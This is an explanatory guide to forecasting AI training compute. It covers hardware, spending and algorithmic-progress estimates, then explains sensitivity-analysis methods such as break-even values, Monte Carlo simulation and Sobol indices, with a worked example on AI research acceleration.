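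## Setting ranges for hardware, spending and algorithmic progress

The margin also depends on the compute supply. Analysts can estimate this from prices, sales records and chip specifications, so they can set narrower ranges for hardware than for the brain. Algorithmic progress is much less certain, with published figures ranging from 1x a year (no progress) to about 60x.

### Three ways to count the same hardware

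The compute available to a training run is

supply = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips keep up in practice. An analyst can get the peak speed from any of three resources:

- money: spending × FLOP/s per dollar
- chips: number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
- power: watts × FLOP per joule

All three describe the same cluster of chips, and the one that gives the lowest figure limits the supply. Combining growth in spending with growth in the number of chips is a mistake, because the money pays for the chips.

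In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the starting point is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Its peak speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and it costs $24,000 to $48,000 including servers and networking. At $34,000 each, a billion dollars buys 29,400 of them. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they deliver

29,400 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 s) = 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

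The H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers. Someone who copies the 8-bit speed from the specification sheet and forgets utilisation gets 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times too much. If the true utilisation is 20%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the error is tenfold. Epoch AI points out that its starting speed could mean 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation or 8-bit numbers at 25%, so it is safer to set one range for the delivered speed rather than separate ranges for number format and utilisation.

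Spending is also easy to misread, because a developer still owns the cluster after the run. Epoch AI assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value each year, so the cluster loses about 12% of its purchase price over 100 days. The run above therefore costs about $115 million in hardware, and a forecaster who enters the full $1 billion overstates that cost by a factor of almost nine.

The growth rates in the next table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *Chip performance per dollar*, with two exceptions. The energy rate comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The rate for chips per cluster is an Epoch AI figure for 2019 to 2025 that appears in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's slide deck. Most of the other values come from Epoch AI's 2025 projection.

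| Factor | Latest value or growth | Range | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5x a year | $30 billion to $1 trillion for the largest cluster in 2030 | Treating the price of a cluster as the cost of one run |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.49x a year | 1.36x to 1.66x (90% interval) | Fitting the trend to a short period |
| FLOP per joule | 1.4x a year | 1.5 × 10^12 to 10^13 today, depending on the method | Using a chip's rating for a whole data centre |
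| Power for AI data centres | 11 GW in 2024 | 45 to 327 GW in 2030 | Assigning all of it to training |
| Chips per cluster | 1.6x a year | Largest site equals 1.5 million H100s; one planned for 2028 equals 3.7 million | Multiplying by growth in spending as well |
| Utilisation | About 40% | 20% to 60% | Leaving it out |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | Factor of 2 in peak speed | Comparing speeds in different formats |
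| Length of the run | 100 days | 100 days to 9 months | Counting a cluster's output for a whole year |

Small differences in annual growth compound, so the interval for FLOP/s per dollar implies a gain of anywhere from 22-fold to 160-fold over ten years. Growth was also uneven. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over ten years, the first rate would give a 1.8-fold gain and the second a 1,000-fold gain. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, the price used is what the companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

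Estimates of FLOP per joule differ widely even for today's hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note its publisher calls rough, gives about 10^13. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI says the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. These figures give 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at the H100's peak 16-bit speed, about a seventh of Forethought's figure. A lower-precision number format and the power used for cooling could explain much of the difference.

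That data centre could deliver 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, ten times the compute used in the largest known training run, that of Grok 4.

### What could limit scaling before 2030

Epoch AI's 2025 projection has three scenarios for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030: $30 billion if AI disappoints investors, $200 billion if the trend continues, and $1 trillion if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. The highest is about 33 times the lowest, but Epoch AI also describes its uncertainty about investment as a factor of about 300. An analyst who borrows the range has to decide which factor to use.

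Power is the strongest constraint. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have about 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Training would take 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely. Training needed even more power in its first drafts, which put the largest cluster at about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI then cut the median figure by a third and halved the aggressive one. Separate evidence about electricity supported these cuts. Without such evidence, changing an input because the output looks wrong is often a bad sign.

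Epoch AI names chip manufacturing as the other main constraint, but thinks power and chips will probably allow training compute to keep growing at its historical rate until 2030. It thinks a shortage of training data is unlikely to stop growth before then, partly because developers can train on AI-generated data. Latency, the delay as signals pass between chips, could also limit a training run, because some steps have to wait for others however many chips there are. Epoch AI's projection does not include latency among its six inputs. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so work on a cluster for 2030 has to start by about 2028.

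These scenarios provide a check on the compute supply used earlier for the invented claim about 2030. That supply, 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, came from extending growth of 5x a year from Grok 4. Suppose instead that a billion dollars bought 10^26 FLOP in mid-2023, and that FLOP/s per dollar grows at 1.3x a year, the median rate in Epoch AI's projection. By mid-2030, a dollar would buy 6.3 times as much compute as in mid-2023. The table compares the result with 5 × 10^29 FLOP, the low end of the invented requirement.

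| Cost of the largest cluster | FLOP in 100 days | Margin at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.4 OOM |
| $200 billion | 1.3 × 10^29 | 0.6 OOM |
| $1 trillion | 6.3 × 10^29 | −0.1 OOM |

The claim that the system cannot be trained in 2030 failed when supply was estimated by extending the trend in compute. It now holds in two scenarios and narrowly fails in the third. The results differ because of spending. At these prices, a cluster able to supply 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP would cost $2.4 trillion, or $0.9 trillion if FLOP/s per dollar grows at 1.49x a year instead. Anyone who extends the trend in compute is also forecasting spending, and should check whether the implied budget is believable.

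### How far chips can still improve

Physical limits show how much further hardware can improve, but not how quickly it will. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that energy efficiency can still improve about 200-fold within the current type of chip technology. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in about 16 years.

Other technologies could go further. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes ten erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 OOM above its figure for today's chips. If today's chips achieve only 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, the gap is 7.3 OOM. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory exceed this limit.

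The number of chips could grow as well. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000-fold, which brings the total possible growth to about 5 orders of magnitude. These limits are far too high to constrain a forecast for 2030. Four years of growth at 40% a year would improve efficiency less than fourfold, while a 200-fold improvement may be possible with present technology.

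### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of working with such limited data. One is to fix a level of capability and plot how the compute needed to reach it has fallen. The other is to fit an equation that relates compute, capability and time.

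*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the source of the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier. It uses an equation for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently the methods use parameters and data. The researchers assumed that both factors grow exponentially with the calendar year. They found that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3 each year. With updated data, the 95% interval is 1.5x to 64x.

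A later estimate uses scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, instead of the loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in each of three generations of its Llama family. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

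Dividing by k makes this result sensitive to errors in k. The first two generations of Llama give 5x and 4x a year, while the third has a lower k and gives 20x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The range widens to between 1x and 50x when it includes the statistical error within each generation. The estimates of k come from only twelve models, four in each generation.

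The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to repeat something that a developer has already achieved. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). At each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for low training compute. The median slope is 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights is 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

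The average depends heavily on one level, where the slope is about 30,000x a year and is estimated from six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average falls from 57x to 25x. In the discussion of the full post, a critic attributed the result to two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable and its estimates probably too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and newer models use more compute at inference, but agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

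| Estimate | Yearly factor | Interval | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* | 2.5x | 1.8x to 6x (80%) | 4.0 OOM |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | 4.8 OOM |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 7.8 OOM |
| Best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 10 OOM |
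| Catch-up, median slope | 16x | | 12 OOM |
| Overall view of the MIRI post's author | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 13 OOM |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 57x | | 17.6 OOM |

A forecast of when someone will first build human-level AI should not use a catch-up rate. Once a strong model exists, developers can use its output to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't help reach higher ones. Catch-up rates are better suited to forecasting how soon others can copy a system.

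### Selection bias

In the 2024 equation, every developer has equally good methods in a given year. In practice, some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this distorts the estimate.

Whitfill argues that the equation could either underestimate or overestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models improve for both reasons, but the equation attributes all of the improvement to data, so its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods instead let developers use less data, the estimate is too high.

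He tested the size of the effect with simulated models, using the real dataset sizes and years. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the 3x figure is too high. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, whereas the 2024 paper found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests that the rate may be about nine times too high. The rate here is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so correcting the whole estimate this way would reduce 3x to about 1.13x a year. He calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 paper attributes the low β to the size of the models in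 its data.

Ho and colleagues partly avoided the problem by measuring k among models with the same recipe, but they still had to infer the yearly rise in b from models that developers chose to build. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

### Progress that depends on scale

Both equations also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small language model. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies published gains can therefore count the same saving more than once.

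By contrast, the advantage of Transformers, the design behind today's language models, over LSTMs grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold. Multiplying this by 3.7 for a better division of compute between parameters and data, and by 2.6 for all other improvements, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. This is 2.1x a year since 2012, compared with 2.8x in the 2024 paper. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the total depends on a long extrapolation.

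The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same improvement. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which amounts to no yearly progress. A rate measured against an old method may therefore be a poor guide to how much further present methods will improve.

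If algorithmic gains depend on scale, they would slow when compute stopped growing. An analyst who samples the two rates independently will include many cases in which compute stalls while algorithms keep improving quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* surveys past advances and reports that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which suggests that the two rates are linked.

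Better training data may be the other main source of progress. If efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by changes in design alone. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved during a year with little growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. The two sources affect a forecast differently, since progress from data could continue after compute stops growing.

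### Why errors in growth rates matter more with time

An error in a level keeps the same size. If an analyst assumes 60% utilisation and the true figure is 20%, supply is too high by half an order of magnitude in every year of the forecast. An error in a growth rate accumulates:

error in OOM = years × log10(assumed factor / true factor)

The difference between 3x and 6x a year grows from 0.3 OOM after one year to 3 OOM, a factor of 1,024, after ten. It exceeds the whole range for utilisation in less than two years, and the four-OOM range for the brain in about 13.

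This calculation applies to a rate that is wrong in the same direction every year. If progress only varies from year to year around the assumed rate, good and bad years partly cancel and the total error grows with the square root of time, so a yearly error of 0.3 OOM becomes about 1 OOM after ten years. Most of the disagreement over algorithmic progress is about the long-run average, where the error grows in proportion to time.

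Extreme rates of progress may also run into limits. Forethought estimates that software could still improve training efficiency by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Progress at 57x a year would use up the midpoint in less than seven years. This estimate starts from the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, so it depends on the estimate of the brain's compute.

### What a forecasting tournament found

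Informed people disagree about these inputs even when they forecast similar quantities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

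| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Multiplying FLOP per dollar by the cost of the run gives 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP for Cotra and 2.5 × 10^25 for the superforecasters, a gap of 2.2 OOM. Lower prices and higher spending together multiply physical compute by 1.74 a year with Cotra's figures and by 1.29 with the superforecasters'. If both rates held for 25 years, the gap would widen by 3.3 OOM. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress would offset part of this.

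Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get on chips, while the tournament asked about retail prices. The tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition, where she expects progress to be easier than on the general abilities she was forecasting.

Cotra and the superforecasters differed more on spending. Cotra estimated how much companies would be willing to pay for a transformative system and worked backwards from that. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run so far had passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2024.

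Cotra's model gives a probability of about 46% that enough compute to train transformative AI will be available by 2050. The probability falls to about 20% with the superforecasters' median inputs, 7% with their most conservative inputs and 32% with their most aggressive ones. Cotra's overall median date in 2020 was 2050, and the superforecasters' inputs move it to about 2090. Hadshar finds that the growth of spending contributes most to the change. All these results use Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement. If the requirement is at the low end of that distribution, transformative AI could arrive very soon even with the superforecasters' inputs.

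With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

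## Finding which inputs decide the answer

Once every input has a range, an analyst can work out which inputs could change the conclusion. The quickest method takes a line of algebra, and the most thorough takes thousands of runs of the model. Most compute estimates are short formulas that a laptop can run thousands of times in a second, so computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at the quick method. Knowing what each method leaves out is harder than running it.

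### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the conclusion reverses. Consider again the invented claim that nobody will be able to train a system in 2030 because it needs 5 × 10^32 FLOP. Supply starts at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows 5x a year for five years. Setting the margin to zero and solving for the requirement, then for growth, gives

requirement = (5 × 10^26) × 5^5 = 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP

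growth = 10^(6/5) = 16x a year

The claim stops holding if the compute requirement is at least 2.5 orders of magnitude below the central estimate. The range extends 3 orders of magnitude below that estimate, so a lower requirement could overturn the claim on its own. A different growth rate could not, because compute would have to grow 16x a year, far above Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x.

This method needs no distributions, and readers who distrust the analyst's ranges can compare the break-even value with their own view. But each break-even value depends on the values of the other inputs. If growth is 6x a year, the break-even requirement rises to 3.9 × 10^30 FLOP, and the central estimate has to be wrong by only 2.1 OOM to reach it. The method also doesn't show how likely an input is to reach its break-even value.

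### One input at a time

The earlier comparison of the requirement and growth was a one-at-a-time analysis, in which each input moved to the ends of its range while the other stayed at its central value. Analysts often present the results in a tornado plot, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

This works well when the effects of the inputs add up, as they do in a model that only multiplies and divides, once the analyst takes logarithms. For example,

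margin = log10(requirement) − log10(spending) − log10(FLOP per dollar)

Suppose the three terms are independent, with standard deviations of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 OOM. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent terms add up even when the terms themselves are subtracted:

1.0² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 1.34

The requirement therefore accounts for about 75% of the variance, spending for 19% and FLOP per dollar for 7%. One-at-a-time analysis ranks the inputs in the same order, but its bars make the smaller inputs look more important than they are. The requirement's bar is only 56% of the combined length because the bars show standard deviations, and the shares of variance depend on the squares of those deviations.

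The squares also determine how much we would gain from better data. The standard deviation of the margin is √1.34, or 1.16 OOM. Knowing FLOP per dollar exactly would reduce it only to 1.12, whereas halving the uncertainty about the requirement would reduce it to 0.77.

Even in this additive case, varying one input at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is. Suppose the central margin is 2 OOM and the inputs follow normal distributions. Moving each input in turn to the unfavourable end of its 90% interval leaves margins of 0.4, 1.2 and 1.5 OOM, so no single input makes the margin negative. But when all three vary at once, the margin is below zero about 4% of the time.

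*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis. The ranges of three inputs form a cube with the central case in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every point tested lies within or on a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, and the analysis leaves the rest unexplored.

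The unexplored corners are where several inputs are unfavourable at once, so they matter a great deal to a claim of impossibility. But their volume alone doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong. In an additive model, the analyst can work out the result at any corner by adding the separate effects, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* accepts one-at-a-time methods for models that are known to be linear. Only 7% of the 280 papers it reviewed clearly had a linear model, yet about a third used these methods. The paper suggests that modellers do so because they trust their central case, because a single change is easy to interpret, and because a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together.

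### When inputs interact

The formula for a waiting time, years = gap / growth, is not additive. Growth here is in OOM a year, so 0.7 means a yearly factor of 5. Suppose that the gap is between 8 and 16 OOM, with a central value of 12, and that growth is between 0.4 and 1.1 OOM a year, with a central value of 0.7. The waiting times in years are:

| | Growth 0.4 | Growth 0.7 | Growth 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
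| Gap of 8 OOM | 20.0 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Gap of 12 OOM | 30.0 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Gap of 16 OOM | 40.0 | 22.9 | 14.5 |

One-at-a-time analysis uses only the middle row and the middle column, which run from about 11 to 30 years. Including the corners widens the range to 7–40 years. Doubling the gap from 8 to 16 OOM adds 20 years when growth is slow but only 7 when it is fast. The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

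A small gap combined with fast growth closes in 7.3 years, and both values are within the ranges that the analyst accepted at the start. One-at-a-time tests miss this combination. The shortest wait they produce is 10.9 years, so they would wrongly support a claim that the gap cannot close within ten years.

With two inputs, it is easy to check all four corners, which are the combinations of each input's lowest and highest values. Ten inputs have 1,024 corners, and checking them doesn't show how often such extreme combinations would occur.

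### Drawing all the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different results are. The analyst chooses a distribution for each input, draws one value from each, calculates the result and repeats this many times. If the gap and growth are independent and every value within their ranges is equally likely, the median wait is 16 years, and 90% of the draws fall between 9.4 and 29.8 years. About 18% fall outside the range from one-at-a-time analysis, most of them below it. The gap closes within ten years in 8% of the draws, so on these inputs it probably won't close that soon, but it could. Waits of close to 40 years are also possible, but only 5% of the draws exceed 30.

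The number of draws limits the precision of these shares. If a share p of N draws has some property, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.3 percentage points for 8% of 10,000 draws. More draws reduce this error, but not the error from a badly chosen range.

Averaging several experts' ranges can easily hide their disagreement, because the averaged range can be narrower than the spread between the experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by simulating each expert's estimates separately and then combining the results.

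Varying all the inputs can also expose mistakes in the model. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* remarks that modellers who run such an analysis usually find an error. In a compute estimate, a random draw might produce a training run that uses more electricity than the world generates, which would mean the model lacks a limit on power.

The draws also show which inputs cause the spread. An analyst can plot the results against each input, or separate the draws in which the claim holds from those in which it fails and compare their inputs. In the example, every draw with a wait of less than ten years has growth above 0.8 OOM a year and a gap below 11 OOM, so a critic of the claim would need evidence for both conditions. Many analysts never do this. According to the same review, analysts in medicine often run a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty, then return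 to one-at-a-time analysis to rank the inputs.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the result's variance comes from each input. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Ilya Sobol′ splits a model into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a part for all the inputs together. If the inputs are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the result, and each part's share of that variance is its Sobol index.

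Two indices are in common use. Y is the result, X_i is the input of interest, and X_~i stands for all the other inputs. E is an average, Var is a variance, and the vertical bar means "given". The first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

An input's sensitivity index is the share of the variance in the waiting time that an analyst could expect to remove by learning that input's true value while the others stay uncertain. To calculate it for growth, the analyst fixes growth at one value, averages the waiting time over all possible gaps, and repeats this for every value of growth. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the waiting time.

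The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term* defines an input's total index as the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other input. For growth, one would fix all the other inputs, measure the variance that remains, and average it over all possible values of those inputs. If the inputs are independent, the total index equals the input's first-order index plus the share of the variance due to each interaction that involves the input.

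In the waiting-time example with uniform distributions, the variance is 38.7 years squared. Growth alone contributes 26.5, the gap alone contributes 11.1, and their interaction contributes 1.0. The first-order indices are therefore 69% for growth and 29% for the gap. The total indices are 71% and 31%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

The interaction between the gap and growth accounts for only about 3% of the variance, but it shifts the extremes. Adding their separate effects to the central wait of 17.1 years would give a range of 5.2 to 35.7 years, whereas the true range is 7.3 to 40 years. Variance measures the spread of the results as a whole, so an interaction with a small index can still affect a claim about extremes.

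Ranking inputs by their first-order indices can fail badly when interactions are large. Sobol′ describes two chemical elements that matter mainly through compounds containing both. The index for the pair is large even though each element's first-order index is small. A sum of first-order indices well below 100% is a sign that the ranking is incomplete.

The first-order index helps to decide which input to research, because it measures how much learning that input's true value would be expected to reduce the variance of the estimate. The total index is better for deciding which inputs need no further attention. If it is close to zero, the analyst can fix the input at a typical value without changing the results much. Sobol′ proved a limit on the error this causes. If the fixed value is drawn at random from the input's range, there is at least an even chance that the error, as a share of the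 variance, is less than three times the total index, or less than 3% for an input with a total index of 1%.

Neither index requires the averages in its definition to be calculated one by one. For the total index, the analyst draws all the inputs, calculates Y, redraws only the input of interest and calculates a new result, Y′. Over many repetitions,

T_i = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 × Var(Y))

This repeats one-at-a-time analysis from thousands of random starting points instead of one central case. For the first-order index, the analyst keeps the input of interest, redraws all the others and measures how similar the two results are. In the usual design, a model with k inputs needs N × (k + 2) runs to estimate both indices for every input from N starting points. With six inputs and 10,000 starting points, that is 80,000 runs. *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global* (Tarantola and Saltelli, 2011) recommends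 a version of this procedure that Saltelli and colleagues published in 2010.

### Choices that change the ranking

The same formula with the same ranges can produce quite different indices. In the next table, triangular distributions peak at the central value and fall to zero at both ends of the range. All other distributions are uniform. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Result and distributions | Growth alone | Gap alone | Interaction |
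|---|---|---|---|
| Years, both uniform | 69% | 29% | 3% |
| Years, triangular for growth | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Years, triangular for the gap | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Logarithm of years | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Yes or no: within 20 years | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Yes or no: within 10 years | 18% | 22% | 59% |

The shape of an input's distribution matters because it determines how often the input comes near the ends of its range. For a given range, a symmetric triangular distribution has half the variance of a uniform one. The triangular distribution is reasonable if there is evidence for the central value, but choosing it only because a peak looks natural makes the input seem less important than the evidence justifies.

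Taking the logarithm of the waiting time removes the interaction, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. Interactions therefore depend partly on how the analyst expresses the result. Logarithms also help when growth might be close to zero. If the range for growth extended to zero, the waiting time would have infinite variance, so its Sobol indices would not exist.

Changing the deadline can reverse the ranking. Growth matters most to whether the gap closes within 20 years, but the size of the gap has a slightly higher first-order index when the deadline is ten years. Closing the gap that soon requires both a small gap and fast growth, so learning only one of them removes little of the uncertainty. No input matters most for every deadline in this model, so an analyst testing a claim about a date should calculate the indices for that date.

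**Cutting off the tails.** Analysts often turn an uncertain range into hard limits because the software takes a minimum and a maximum as inputs. In the additive example, suppose the central margin is 3 OOM instead of 2. With full normal distributions, the margin is below zero in about 0.5% of draws. If the analyst treats each input's 90% interval as a hard limit, the lowest possible margin is 0.04 OOM, so the claim holds in every draw. Failure then looks impossible, but only because the limits exclude the input values that would cause it.

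Removing the tail of an input's distribution can also change the ranking of inputs, because it reduces that input's share of the total variance. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and a uniform distribution over the base-10 logarithm of that range has a variance of 1.33. Suppose an analyst moves a tenth of the probability to values between 10^17 and 10^21, as a rough allowance for the long tail he describes. The variance rises to 2.77. If the other inputs have a combined variance of 1, the brain's share of the total rises from 57% to 73%.

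**Correlated inputs.** So far, the inputs have been treated as independent, but in a compute estimate they often move together. Suppose physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each have a growth rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year. After ten years, the standard deviation of each is 2 OOM. The standard deviation of their combined effect is 2.8 OOM if they are independent and 3.8 OOM if their correlation is 0.8. A positive correlation is plausible because large advances in methods have often needed a lot of compute.

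Correlation can also reduce the spread of the margin. In the additive example, companies might spend more when a target turns out to need more compute. With a correlation of 0.6 between the requirement and spending, the standard deviation of the margin falls from 1.16 to 0.86 OOM.

Sobol indices become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two growth rates, each has a first-order index of 90% and a total index of 10%. The first-order indices are high because learning either rate also reveals much about the other. They add up to 180%, so they can't be read as shares of the variance. Once one rate is known, learning the other reduces the variance only a little, which is why the total indices are low. The procedure that Tarantola and Saltelli recommend is for independent inputs only.

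One solution is to treat the correlated inputs as a group and calculate a single sensitivity index for it. The index won't show how much each input matters, but the evidence may not be good enough to separate them. If the analyst knows why the inputs move together, it is better to make the common cause a separate input, like the estimate of the brain's compute that several biological anchors share.

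### A full application: can AI research accelerate itself?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies these methods to the question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating as AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. It assumes that the amount of physical compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

In his model, this requires progress in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the fixed supply of compute is spread over more tasks, so AI does less on each.

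Each condition is a ratio that must exceed one:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is efficiency progress, and g_R is growth in research staff, a proxy for the effort that produced past progress. The capability ratio uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It grows at the rate g_h, and s is the share of that growth due to better software. The tail index k describes how research work is divided between shorter and longer tasks. When k is at its baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The substitution elasticity σ measures how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others, where zero means not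 at all.

The three growth rates are natural logarithms, so an efficiency rate of 0.92 means a factor of e^0.92, or 2.5x, a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Growth in the time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
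| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution elasticity, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |

At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so the answer is yes. But a break-even analysis shows that the answer would reverse if efficiency progress were only about 6% lower.

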